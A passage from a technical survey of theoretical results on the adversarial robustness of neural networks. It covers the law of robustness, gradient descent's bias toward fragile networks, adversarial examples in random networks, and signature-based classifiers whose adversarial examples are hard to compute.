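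These experiments agree with the law but test it only weakly. The law sets an upper limit on stability, and a network can be far below that limit for other reasons. The margins are also estimates from attacks, capped at 2.0 when no attack succeeded. Attacks succeeded on more than 90% of inputs, and a better attack might have found a smaller change for those inputs.

### When fitting the noise does the damage

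*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) studies models of any size that fit every training example almost exactly. The models predict a number, and each training value is the true value plus normally distributed noise. The inputs are spread over a d-dimensional cube, with a density that is nowhere too high or too low. An attacker may move a new input by up to r.

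Without an attack, interpolation need not slow down learning. The model can follow a good estimate nearly everywhere and jump to the noisy values only in tiny regions around the training points, which a random input almost never hits. If the input lies within r of a training point, an attacker can move it into such a region. While nrᵈ is small, the probability of this is of the order of nrᵈ, and Peng and Yang proved that the extra squared error is of the same order. Once nrᵈ is no longer small, the error stops shrinking as the data grow. Eventually it increases like log(nrᵈ), and the model does worse than one that always outputs zero.

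More data therefore make an interpolating model less robust if r stays the same. In one simulation with a single input variable and r = 0.1, going from 80 to 300 examples raised the error under attack from 1.23 to 2.25 for an interpolating method, but lowered it from 0.19 to 0.12 for a method that smooths out the noise. Peng and Yang also proved that the extra error disappears if the model is allowed to miss each training value by a sufficiently large multiple of √(log n).

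A neural network trained to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower showed a similar effect. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, the ordinary test error rose from 0.60 to 0.68, while the error under attack rose from 1.31 to 3.04. With seven input variables, the effect was smaller. The theory predicts this, because training points are harder to reach in higher dimensions. If the 300 training cars were spread evenly and r were 0.1, an attacker could reach an average of about 12 of them with two variables, but only 0.004 with seven.

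Peng and Yang conclude that no change of architecture can make an interpolating network optimally robust. Their conclusion follows for a fixed dimension and a growing dataset, but is doubtful for photographs. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are at least six times as far apart as the usual attack size, so a mislabelled image is at least that far from every training image that carries its correct label. Memorised noise can still do harm if it affects a network's answers far from the mislabelled image, but this theorem does not show that it must have such distant effects.

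### Robustness on new data

Bubeck and Sellke's law concerns the training error and the steepness of a model, and they left open how these relate to robustness on new inputs. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, provide a partial link. If T is the squared error on the training data and ρ the size of the attack, the training error under attack is at most

(√T + Lρ)².

On new data the error is at least σ² for every model. Suppose σ² = 0.25, T = 0.09 and Lρ = 0.1. The training error under attack is then at most 0.16, which is at least 0.09 below the error on new data. A smoother model has a larger guaranteed gap only because its training error under attack is lower, and its error on new data need not be any higher.

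More and colleagues derive a lower bound on L from this gap. The bound is again of order n^(1/d) over all smooth functions, and for functions with a small error under attack it also depends on ρ. Neither bound includes the number of parameters, so neither shows that larger models stay more robust on new data.

### Do these results conflict?

The law of robustness is compatible with the finding that interpolation harms robustness. Bubeck and Sellke compare models that have all memorised noise, and the small ones must be steep. Peng and Yang compare models that have memorised noise with models that have not, and find that memorising it reduces robustness at every size.

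The two theorems are compatible because they treat dimension differently. The sum of bumps can fit all the noise and still be smooth, but only when the dimension is high enough to keep the training points about 1 apart, so that a small change to a new input never reaches a training point. Peng and Yang keep the dimension fixed while the number of examples grows. The training points therefore crowd together, and no function can fit their noisy values and remain smooth, even with unlimited parameters. In both settings, the theorem doesn't apply to a model whose training error stays at or above the noise level, and neither theorem determines how robust that model will be.

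## Proofs about the networks gradient descent finds

A large network can usually fit the same training examples in many ways, some robust and some fragile. The training algorithm affects which of these solutions the network reaches. Gradient descent tends to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, a tendency called its implicit bias. For networks with one hidden layer, usually called two-layer networks, several theorems show that this bias leads to fragile solutions on data for which robust ones exist. Other theorems show that with finer labels or a different activation function, gradient descent can reach robust solutions instead.

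### Where gradient flow ends up

Most of these proofs concern gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and a loss such as exp(−y·g(x)), where g(x) is the network's score and y is the true label, +1 or −1. This loss never reaches zero, so once the network classifies every training example correctly, larger parameters can always reduce the loss further, and the parameters grow without limit. But multiplying every parameter of a two-layer ReLU network by 10 multiplies the score by 100 and leaves every predicted label the same. Only the direction of the parameter vector, meaning the proportions between the parameters, affects the predicted labels.

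Lyu and Li in 2019, and Ji and Telgarsky in 2020, proved where this direction settles. Let θ be the list of all the parameters. If gradient flow gets the loss low enough to classify every training example correctly, the direction of θ converges to that of a stationary point of the following problem:

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·g(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

A stationary point (a "KKT point" in the literature) satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, but it might not even be a local minimum.

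For a linear classifier, the solution to this problem is also the most robust one. An input with score 1 lies 1/‖w‖ from the decision boundary, so the smallest weights that satisfy the constraints put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. In a network with a hidden layer, small parameters do not guarantee a large distance between the examples and the boundary.

### Small parameters, small distances

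Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example that is easy to check by hand. Take 10,000 inputs with 10,000 coordinates each. The i-th input is 100 in coordinate i and zero elsewhere, and half of the inputs have label +1. Two networks, each with one hidden neuron per input, give every example a score of exactly +1 or −1, as its label requires:

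- In the robust network, neuron j computes ReLU(0.02·xⱼ − 1).
- In the fragile network, neuron j computes ReLU(0.01·xⱼ).

In the robust network, each example activates only its own neuron. An attacker has to move the input by at least 50 to switch that neuron off or any other on. In the fragile network, all the other neurons are exactly at their threshold, so any increase in their coordinates activates them. An attacker can move a positive example a distance of only 2.8 by adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative examples. Each of those 5,000 neurons then lowers the score by 0.0004, and together they take it from +1 to −1.

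Yet the fragile network has much smaller parameters. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant, and dividing its outgoing weight by the same constant, doesn't change the network's output. When these constants are chosen to minimize ‖θ‖², it is about 20,000 for the robust network and 200 for the fragile one. The difference comes almost entirely from the robust network's biases of −1, which make it robust by keeping its neurons inactive on other inputs.

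### Every stationary point is fragile

Vardi and colleagues turned this example into a theorem about m training examples of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Let p be the largest absolute inner product between two of them. The theorem holds when m is at most about d/(3(p + 1)) and both labels are reasonably common. A robust network exists for such data, and changing its answer on any training example takes a perturbation of nearly √d/4 or more.

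The networks that gradient flow converges to are different. For every stationary point, a single vector

z = η·(y₁x₁ + … + yₘxₘ),

with a suitable η > 0, changes the answer on all the training examples. The attacker subtracts z from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. Its length is at most of the order of √(d/m). If the examples are exactly perpendicular and m is proportional to d, this is a constant, while the robust network withstands changes of order √d.

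Such a vector exists because the first-order conditions require each hidden neuron's weights to be a combination of the training inputs that activate it. If the neuron raises the score, positive examples enter its weights with a plus sign and negative examples with a minus sign. The signs are reversed if it lowers the score. Subtracting z therefore reduces the input to every neuron that raises the score and increases the input to every neuron that lowers it. Some score-lowering neurons may be inactive at first, but the same conditions keep them near their threshold. The first part of the change activates them, and the rest lowers the score to −1.

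Apart from its length, z depends only on the training data, so an attacker who has the data can compute its direction with one sum, without seeing the network. The same direction works against every network that gradient flow could converge to, whatever its width or starting point. The attack shows two effects that practitioners have long observed: one perturbation can fool a network on many inputs, and a perturbation made for one network often fools others. Earlier work had proved the existence of small adversarial perturbations in untrained networks with random weights, but training changes those weights.

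The condition on m is so restrictive that it allows only about a dozen examples when they are random points in 10,000 dimensions. With a dozen examples, √(d/m) is about 29, which is larger than the robust network's guaranteed distance of about 24, so the theorem separates the two networks only in much higher dimensions. The theorem also covers only the training examples, not new inputs.

In experiments, the effect extended well beyond these limits. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points with labels assigned by coin toss, using dimensions d from 100 to 1,000 and up to d^1.5 examples. A single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the network's classification of at least 92% of the training examples, and widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

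### Accurate on new data, and still fragile

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to new inputs. The data come from k clusters, each with its own label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. Each point is its cluster's centre plus normal noise of standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in each coordinate. The training set needs only k examples, up to logarithmic factors, and can be far larger than the dimension.

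With high probability, the network at every stationary point then classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, even if it has far more parameters than there are examples. But adding or subtracting a vector of length about √(d/k) changes the network's answer on nearly all of these inputs. This vector is again a signed sum, now of the cluster centres. A network with one neuron per cluster, each with a suitable negative bias, is just as accurate and withstands changes of length up to √d/8.

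The training data are sufficient for a robust classifier. If σ is 1/√d, copying the label of the nearest training example gives a classifier that is accurate and withstands input changes of order √d. The theorem holds for networks of any width, so making them wider doesn't remove the fragility. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, by contrast, gives a minimum size for a smooth fit to noisy labels.

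The constants in the proof again make the theorem much narrower than it first appears. With exactly perpendicular cluster centres, 10,000 dimensions and σ = 0.01, the theorem allows up to 26 clusters. With σ = 1, even two clusters require about 1.4 million dimensions. Frei and colleagues also need k, the number of clusters, to be large, because otherwise √(d/k) is not much smaller than √d.

### Feature averaging

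These theorems describe how the final networks behave, but not what their neurons compute. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that when training starts from very small random weights, every important neuron ends up pointing in one of two directions, the average of the positive cluster centres or the average of the negative ones. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved this for a slightly different setting, in which the cluster centres are exactly perpendicular and training adjusts only the first layer. Their proof covers ordinary gradient descent after a finite number of steps, rather than in the limit of infinite training.

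A network of this kind is accurate because the average of the positive centres has a positive inner product with each of them. But it is sensitive to changes along all the centres at once. An attacker can move an input slightly away from every positive centre and slightly towards every negative one, and each of these movements shifts the score in the same direction. With 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, a total change of length 10 is enough to change the classification, although the centres are 141 apart.

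Averaging also makes the parameters small. In the example with 10,000 perpendicular inputs, two averaging neurons are enough to give every input the right score. This network has ‖θ‖² of 2.8, compared with 200 for the fragile network and 20,000 for the robust one, and changing an input by a length of 1 flips its answer.

The proof by Li and colleagues assumes that d is at least on the order of k¹⁰, which is ten billion dimensions for ten clusters, ignoring constants. They saw the same averaging in a simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions, so the assumption is probably much stronger than necessary.

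### Finer labels

Li and colleagues then trained a similar network to predict which cluster an input belongs to, rather than only its class. To get a two-class answer, they added up the predicted probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracted those of the negative ones. They proved that gradient descent now aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre, and that the resulting classifier withstands input changes of order √d, the best possible up to a constant factor.

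Finer labels rule out pure averaging, because a neuron that responds equally to all the positive clusters cannot distinguish them. But they do not guarantee that the network is robust. Li and colleagues constructed a network in which the neuron for each cluster points towards the sum of all the centres in its class, plus one extra copy of its own centre. This network has almost no loss on the cluster labels but is vulnerable to changes of order √(d/k). The robust result therefore depends on gradient descent finding the separated solution rather than this one.

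Li and colleagues tested the idea by merging the ten classes of photographs in CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. A network trained on the original ten labels withstood a standard attack better than one trained on the two merged labels, and the same was true in MNIST when the digits were merged into odd and even. But networks trained on the ordinary ten CIFAR-10 labels are still known to be fragile. If feature averaging explains that fragility too, it must involve features finer than the ten classes. They conjecture that networks combine many small, meaningful features of an image in this way.

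### A different activation function

Min and Vidal changed the activation function and kept the coarse labels. In their network, a neuron with weights w responds to an input x with

ReLU(w·x) · cos(x, w)^(p−1),

for inputs of length 1, where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. With p = 1 this is ordinary ReLU. A larger p weakens the response to inputs that the neuron does not point towards. If the positive class has six clusters, for example, a neuron that points to their average has a cosine of 0.41 with each centre. With p = 3, its response to each centre is only a sixth of what it would be with ReLU.

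The exponent p affects the early phase of training, when the weights are still tiny and the neurons mainly change direction. Every cluster that activates a neuron pulls its direction closer or pushes it away. With ReLU, all these clusters act with equal strength, and a score-raising neuron drifts towards the average of the positive centres. With p = 3, the strength is proportional to the square of the cosine of the angle between the neuron and the cluster's centre, so a cluster with twice the cosine pulls four times as hard. A neuron that starts slightly closer to one centre therefore tends to move closer still. Later the neurons keep their directions and grow. If the exponent is too large, the neurons respond to almost nothing and training stalls.

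If the K cluster centres have length 1 and the noise is small enough, a change of size 1/√K can fool a classifier made of averaging neurons, but one with a separate neuron for each cluster and p ≥ 2 withstands changes of up to about 0.71, half the distance between two centres. For two centres with opposite labels, no classifier can withstand larger changes at both, because an attacker could move an input from either one to the midpoint between them.

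In the 2024 paper, Min and Vidal proved only part of the claim that gradient flow finds the second classifier. They showed which directions attract and repel neurons early in training, for a dataset made up of only the cluster centres. A simulation with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions supported the rest of the claim. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) gave a full proof for clusters with normal noise and perpendicular centres of equal length. They determined the largest l2 attack that any accurate classifier can withstand on such data, and proved that training by gradient flow without adversarial examples reaches a classifier that withstands it.

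This is one of the few theorems showing that training a nonlinear network reaches the best possible robustness. It requires simple data and an activation function chosen to suit that data. It also concerns gradient flow, so it does not establish how many steps a real algorithm would need.

### Two neurons and two data points

The number of steps can be a serious obstacle, as Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved for a very small example. The inputs are single numbers, and there are only two training examples: −1 with label −1, and +1 with label +1. The network has two neurons:

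g(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂).

The most robust decision boundary is at 0, at a distance of 1 from both examples. Gradient flow converges to it, and so does gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size η. After a while each neuron is active on only one of the examples, and the boundary is at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

From then on, each step changes a neuron's weight and bias by the same amount. The neuron with the larger loss on its example changes faster until the two losses are equal. After that, both biases grow at the same rate, so the numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting values. The boundary approaches 0 only because the weights in the denominator keep growing. But the gradient shrinks exponentially as the weights grow, so the weights grow only like ln(t) after t steps.

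Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that for almost every starting point with a low enough loss, the gap to the best margin shrinks in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving the gap therefore requires squaring t, since ln(t²) = 2·ln(t).

For example, let w₁ start at 3, w₂ at −1 and both biases at zero, with η = 0.05. The numerator then approaches 1, and the boundary moves as follows:

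| Steps | Distance of the boundary from 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 million | 0.08 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 |
| 10⁴⁴ | 0.01 |

The boundary starts in the best place because the biases are zero, and training moves it away before bringing it slowly back.

Smorodinsky and colleagues call the rate prohibitively slow, which is true for anyone who needs a margin within 1% of the best. But the margin in this example never falls below about 86% of the best, and most starting points do better. They simulated 10,000 runs with a standard random initialisation, and 2,368 reached a low loss. Their formula for the numerator's distribution implies that the numerator ends up below 0.38 in half of such runs, which gives a gap of around 0.03 after a million steps. A gap this small could not explain why an image classifier fails after an invisible change.

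They also argue, plausibly but without proof, that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, since the same slow dynamics could arise in part of the network. Other algorithms reach the best margin much faster in linear models, for instance by increasing the step size as the loss falls. But in a nonlinear network, very large steps can switch ReLU neurons off permanently, and it is unclear whether these algorithms tend toward the same solutions as gradient descent.

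### Adversarial training with large steps

All the theorems so far concern ordinary training. For adversarial training, the theory is most complete for linear classifiers, whose worst-case loss has an exact formula. For logistic loss and l-infinity changes of size up to c, it is

ln( 1 + exp( −y·(w·x) + c‖w‖₁ ) ).

Earlier proofs about gradient descent on this loss needed step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the dimension. For CIFAR-10 images, that would mean steps of around 10⁻²⁴, ignoring constants. Feng and Paudice (2026) removed this restriction in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*. They proved that if some linear classifier withstands every allowed change to the training data, gradient descent with any constant step size converges in direction to the classifier with the largest l2 margin on the attacked data. After t steps, the error in the direction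 is at most a constant times ln(ln t)/ln t, and for some datasets it shrinks no faster than this.

In ordinary logistic regression, a large step size can make the loss go up and down at first, but eventually it only decreases. Feng and Paudice showed that in adversarial training the loss may never stop going up and down. They also showed that for any number of steps T above 64/c, with c below 2, there is a dataset on which the loss after T steps is above a fixed constant, whatever the step size.

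The dataset is a single example with one coordinate equal to 2 and an enormous number of tiny coordinates. The weights on the tiny coordinates should be zero, because the attacker can reverse the sign of those coordinates. But the penalty c‖w‖₁ pushes every non-zero weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight is, so each step overshoots and the weights keep jumping back and forth across zero. Their combined effect can outweigh the progress on the large coordinate.

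For a fixed dataset the loss still falls roughly like 1/t, so the theorem concerns the worst case over all datasets. Its construction uses 16T⁴ tiny coordinates, which is more than 16 million even for the smallest T the theorem allows, so the theorem does not imply that adversarial training is slow on small images.

Feng and Paudice also trained several kinds of neural network on CIFAR-10 and measured the sharpness of the loss, meaning its greatest curvature as the parameters vary. Under ordinary training with large steps, sharpness usually rises to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and stays near it. Under adversarial training, it first rose and then tended to fall. Random changes to the images did not have this effect. Feng and Paudice proved a similar difference for a toy model with two parameters, but neither result shows that lower sharpness makes a network's answers more robust.

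*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) considers models that read a few labelled examples of a new task and then classify another input. It proves that adversarial training with gradient flow can approach the best possible robust performance. However, the theorem covers training only the last layer, where the loss is convex in the trained weights. The loss is not convex when training a deep network.

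### Deep networks, Adam and real data

The result of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky also covers deeper ReLU networks, provided that multiplying all the parameters by a constant only rescales the score. But the proofs that stationary points are fragile cover only two-layer networks, and Vardi and colleagues list deeper networks as an open problem.

Another difficulty is that training reaches a stationary point only in the limit, and may approach it as slowly as it approaches the boundary in the two-neuron example. Vardi and colleagues had to keep raising the step size to bring the loss below 10⁻³⁰. Ordinary training stops much earlier, so the limit may not describe the resulting network well. The finite-time proof by Li and colleagues avoids this problem, but only for exactly perpendicular clusters and small starting weights.

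Practitioners also rarely use plain gradient descent. Many use Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) cites an earlier proof that Adam favours a large margin measured by the l2 norm of the parameters, as gradient descent does. It also cites a 2025 result that Adam's bias can change when training processes the examples in small batches in a fixed order. The theorems about fragile networks may therefore apply to Adam in some settings and not in others.

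Min and Vidal used Adam, with ordinary starting weights, to train their modified networks to separate odd from even digits in MNIST. Robustness to an l-infinity attack increased with p, and accuracy on unaltered digits was slightly higher than with ReLU. However, the neurons had not learned individual digits, so the theory does not explain the improvement. Min and Vidal suggest that it may come from a greater variety of patterns in the hidden layer.

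The number of clusters, K, also limits how much feature averaging can explain. In the idealised model, a network with a separate neuron for each cluster withstands changes √(K/2) times as large as a network whose neurons average the clusters. This factor is only 2.2 for the ten digits of MNIST, and reaching a factor of 10 would take about 200 nearly perpendicular clusters. Photographs may well contain that many distinct features, but these theorems do not show that the features are nearly perpendicular or that deep networks average them.

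## Proofs about how hard adversarial examples are to find

A network with adversarial examples could still be safe in practice if no attacker had enough computing time to find them. Researchers have proved that a fast attack succeeds for some kinds of data and networks, and that every fast attack fails for others, which are built from cryptography. "Fast" here means polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. An attacker with this limit is called "efficient", and one with no limit on computing time is called "unbounded".

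### An efficient attack on independent coordinates

If a model errs on a small share of random bit strings, concentration of measure implies that nearly every string is within relatively few bit flips of an error. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, gave an algorithm that finds these nearby errors. It works for every product distribution, where the n coordinates are independent, and it measures a change by the number of coordinates altered.

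The attack settles the coordinates one at a time. At each point it estimates the probability that the model would err on the finished input if the remaining coordinates were random. To do so, it draws many random endings and counts the errors. It then applies a rule with a small threshold τ:

- If some value of the next coordinate would raise this probability by at least τ, the attacker uses that value.
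- If the coordinate's own value would lower the probability by at least τ, the attacker replaces it with a value that does not.
- Otherwise the coordinate stays as it is.

The probability of error starts at μ, the model's ordinary error rate. Once every coordinate is fixed, it must be 0 or 1, because the model either errs on that input or does not. The coordinates the attacker leaves alone each change the probability by less than τ and do not lower it on average, so together they rarely lower it by much more than τ√n. If τ is well below μ/√n, the probability therefore almost always ends at 1 rather than 0. Each replacement raises the probability by about τ or more, so the attacker makes at most about 1/τ replacements on average.

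The exact bound on the average number of changes that raise the error rate from μ to ρ is

(2/μ) · √( n · ln(2/(1 − ρ)) ).

For ρ = 99%, this gives:

| Coordinates | Changes if μ = 10% | Changes if μ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,600 | 46,000 |
| 1 million | 46,000 | 460,000 |
| 100 million | 460,000 | 4.6 million |

The share of coordinates that the attacker must change shrinks slowly as n grows. With 10,000 coordinates and an error rate of 1%, the bound exceeds the number of coordinates, so it gives no information. At an error rate of 10%, the bound is only slightly below the roughly 5,000 bits changed by a trivial attack on bit strings, which draws random strings until the model errs on one.

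The number of changes actually needed can be far lower. Suppose the model errs whenever a string of 10,000 random bits has at least 5,064 ones, which happens about 10% of the time. Only 1% of strings have fewer than 4,884 ones, so changing at most 180 zeros to ones causes an error on the other 99%. A standard concentration inequality implies that about 300 changes are enough for 99% of strings even when the model errs on only 1%, whichever strings those are, but its proof doesn't show how to find the changes. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody left open how small the initial error can be for an efficient attack to work.

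The attacker must also be able to query the model, draw fresh inputs and obtain the true label of any input they make up. They need true labels because the theorem counts an attack as successful only if the model is wrong about the changed input. Nobody can supply true labels for random patterns of pixels. A variant of the attack that aims only to change the model's answer doesn't need them, but the assumption of independence still fails for photographs.

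### One step along the gradient

For networks with random weights, a much simpler attack works. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied the score

f(x) = (1/√k) · ( a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x) ),

where k is the number of hidden neurons and ψ is the activation function. Each aᵢ is +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and each wᵢ is a normally distributed vector of length about 1. The input x has d coordinates and length √d.

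With high probability, the score and the length of its gradient are then both of order 1. The gradient also barely changes while x moves by much less than √d, so the score is almost linear in that region. If x moves along the gradient in the direction that reduces |f(x)|, the score reaches zero after a distance of about |f(x)| divided by the gradient's length, and a slightly longer step reverses its sign.

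With ReLU neurons and d = 10,000, the input has length 100 and about half the neurons are active. The score is roughly normal with standard deviation 0.71, and the gradient has length about 0.71. The distance to a change of sign is therefore about the absolute value of a standard normal variable, which is below 2 for 95% of networks. A step of length 2 is only 2% of the input's length and switches about 0.6% of the neurons on or off, so the gradient stays nearly the same.

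Computing a gradient takes only a few times as long as running the network, so this search needs very little computation. For ReLU networks, the direction a₁w₁ + … + aₖwₖ also works. It is the same for every input, so the attacker does not need the gradient at x.

### More layers, other widths and convolutions

Daniely and Schacham (2020) gave the first proof that gradient methods find adversarial examples, in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. The proof requires many small gradient steps and a network in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. The theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists. The network is therefore the cause of these adversarial examples, whereas in the theorems about spheres and cubes the cause is the data.

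*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, by Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, extends the single-step result to any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another. The constants grow exponentially with depth. The paper also proves that some limit on depth is necessary, because a random network whose depth grows like a suitable power of d computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples but is useless as a classifier.

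Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed a much wider range of activation functions. They showed that the score is nearly linear along the gradient, the one direction the attack uses, without proving the same for every direction around x.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) extends the earlier work to convolutional networks, but without an algorithm for finding the adversarial examples. The proof uses the fact that rotating the input of a randomly initialised layer is equivalent to choosing different random weights. If the activation functions are odd (ψ(−t) = −ψ(t)), rotations that make the score positive are as common as rotations that make it negative. In high dimensions, nearly every rotation is close to one that gives the score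 the opposite sign, so a slight rotation of the input reverses the answer, though the proof does not identify which rotation does so.

The input to this theorem consists of many positions with d numbers at each, and the guaranteed distance shrinks like 1/√d as d grows. A colour photograph has only three numbers per pixel, so the theorem also gives no useful bound for photographs if each pixel is a position.

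### From random weights to trained ones

All these results describe networks before training. Bartlett and colleagues ask whether trained networks remain nearly linear around their inputs, which would explain their fragility in the same way, but they do not answer the question.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, 2023) gives a partial answer for data that lie on a flat, lower-dimensional surface. In a two-layer network, each gradient step changes a hidden neuron's weights by a combination of training inputs. Training therefore never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to the surface, which keeps its random starting values. The network's gradient in those directions stays large, so a small step off the surface can change the classification. Using smaller starting weights or penalizing large weights reduces the effect.

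Some evidence suggests that adversarial examples remain easy to find after training. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with each image vector scaled to length 28. Gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away from most of 1,000 digits. In Vardi and colleagues' theorem about trained two-layer networks, the attacker finds a successful direction by adding up the training examples with suitable signs. All these networks were trained without defences, and the results do not prove that search is easy for every accurate network.

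### How digital signatures work

Garg and colleagues used digital signatures to show that adversarial examples are hard to find for some classifiers. A signature scheme has three algorithms. The first generates a secret signing key and a matching public verification key. The second uses the signing key to compute a signature for a message. The third uses the verification key to check whether a signature is valid for a message.

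Leslie Lamport's one-time signature scheme shows how this is possible. To sign a single bit, the signer picks two random strings, s₀ and s₁, and publishes h(s₀) and h(s₁), where h is a one-way function. The signature of 0 is s₀ and the signature of 1 is s₁. Anyone can check a signature by applying h to it and comparing the result with the published value. Someone who has seen s₀ and wants to sign a 1 must find a string that h maps to h(s₁), which means inverting h. Longer messages require one such pair for each bit, though other schemes have much shorter signatures, often 512 bits.

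A signature scheme is secure if an efficient attacker who knows the verification key and has seen signatures on other messages has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature for a new message. An attacker with unlimited computing power can always succeed by trying every possible signature. Secure schemes exist if one-way functions do, but Garg and colleagues need a stronger version of this assumption to keep the signatures short enough for their theorem.

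### A classifier that only unbounded attackers can fool

The construction starts with any classification problem and any accurate but fragile classifier for it. Garg and colleagues then change the data as follows:

1. Draw an input x with its label y from the original problem.
2. Generate a fresh pair of keys, sign x and throw the signing key away.
3. Encode the verification key with an error-correcting code, so that a decoder can recover it even if some bits are wrong.
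4. Output x, the signature and the encoded key as the new input. The label is still y.

The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it returns the old classifier's output for x. Otherwise, it gives no output. As in the attack game, an attack fails if the classifier gives no output for the changed input.

Suppose x has 10,000 bits and flipping 50 of them is enough to fool the old classifier on most inputs. The signature has 512 bits. The verification key has 256 bits and is encoded in another 10,000 bits with an error-correcting code that tolerates 1,000 errors. The attacker may flip up to 1,000 bits in total.

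An unbounded attacker flips 50 bits of x, finds a valid signature for the result by brute force and writes it over the old one, which takes at most 562 flips in total. An efficient attacker can make the same 50 changes but cannot compute the signature. They could instead generate their own key pair and sign the altered input, but this works only if the classifier decodes their key instead of the original one. Swapping the keys would take at most 256 flips without the error-correcting code, but with it the classifier still recovers the original key after any 1,000 flips. Changing only the signature does not help, because the classifier then either refuses or gives the same answer as before.

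An efficient attacker's chance of winning is thus at most the old classifier's ordinary error rate plus a negligible amount. The proof is a reduction showing that an attacker who could do better could also forge signatures. The classifier contains no secret, so the bound holds even if the attacker can read its program.

The construction uses a fresh signing key for each input. If all inputs shared one signing key, the learner would need the matching verification key as extra information, and nobody without the signing key could generate new data. But fresh keys also let the attacker try to substitute a key, which is why the construction needs the code.

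This classifier is robust only in a narrow sense. Changing a single bit of x invalidates the signature, so the classifier refuses even inputs altered by harmless noise. An attacker can therefore stop it from classifying an input by flipping one bit. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that some systems cannot refuse, such as one that must classify a traffic sign in real time.

### A version that always answers

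In their second construction, the classifier cannot refuse to answer. Each input contains an encoded message, an encoded verification key and n copies of a short string. The string is a valid signature of the message if the label is 1, and a random string that is not a valid signature if the label is 0. The classifier answers 1 if at least one of the n copies is valid.

An attacker can turn a 1 into a 0 only by spoiling all n copies, which takes at least n flips, more than the limit allows. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires a valid signature in only one copy. An unbounded attacker can find one and write it in, which makes the classifier wrong on every input with label 0, so its risk is at least 1/2. Efficient attackers cannot forge the signature, so the risk against them is practically zero.

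However, a small change to the classifier removes the gap. If it answers 1 only when more than half of the copies are valid, an attacker with any amount of computing power has to change at least about n/2 copies, which again exceeds the limit. A fully robust classifier therefore exists for this problem and is just as easy to compute. The theorem shows that one particular classifier has adversarial examples that are hard to find, but the problem can be solved robustly without relying on that hardness.

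Garg and colleagues get a stronger result by applying the first construction to problems where no efficient learner can find a robust classifier, such as those of Degwekar and colleagues. For the resulting problem, every classifier that an efficient learner produces fails against unbounded attackers, but there is a classifier that withstands efficient attackers because attacks on it are too hard to compute.

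### Why any such gap requires hard problems

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. If efficient attackers fool a trained classifier with probability at most α, and attackers with unlimited computation fool it with probability at least β, where β is noticeably larger, then some problems in NP are hard on average. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding them may take much longer. A problem is hard on average if efficient algorithms fail on nearly all instances from a distribution that is easy to sample.

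The proof turns the search for an adversarial example into the search for a solution to a logical formula. For a trained classifier f and a randomly drawn test input x with label y, the solutions are the inputs x′ that are within the allowed distance of x and satisfy f(x′) ≠ y. Such a formula exists because a computer can check both conditions quickly. The formula has a solution with probability at least β, but any efficient algorithm finds one with probability at most α.

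If α is 5% and β is 50%, half of these formulas have no solution, so they are not yet hard instances in the required sense. The next step is to bundle many formulas together and require solutions to at least 27.5% of them. Nearly every bundle has enough solvable formulas to make this possible. Requiring solutions to many bundles at once reduces an efficient algorithm's chance of success to almost zero.

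The theorem requires that training is efficient, new data are easy to generate and distances are easy to check. Under these conditions, a proof that a classifier's adversarial examples exist but are hard to find would also prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time solution. So researchers have to base such a proof on an unproved assumption, as they do for digital signatures. A proof that no adversarial examples exist doesn't need such an assumption.

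It is unclear whether a gap would also yield useful cryptography, and Garg and colleagues leave the question open. Cryptographers generally need hard problems that someone can generate together with their solutions, but the person who writes down these formulas does not know any adversarial examples either.

### Attackers who may submit any input

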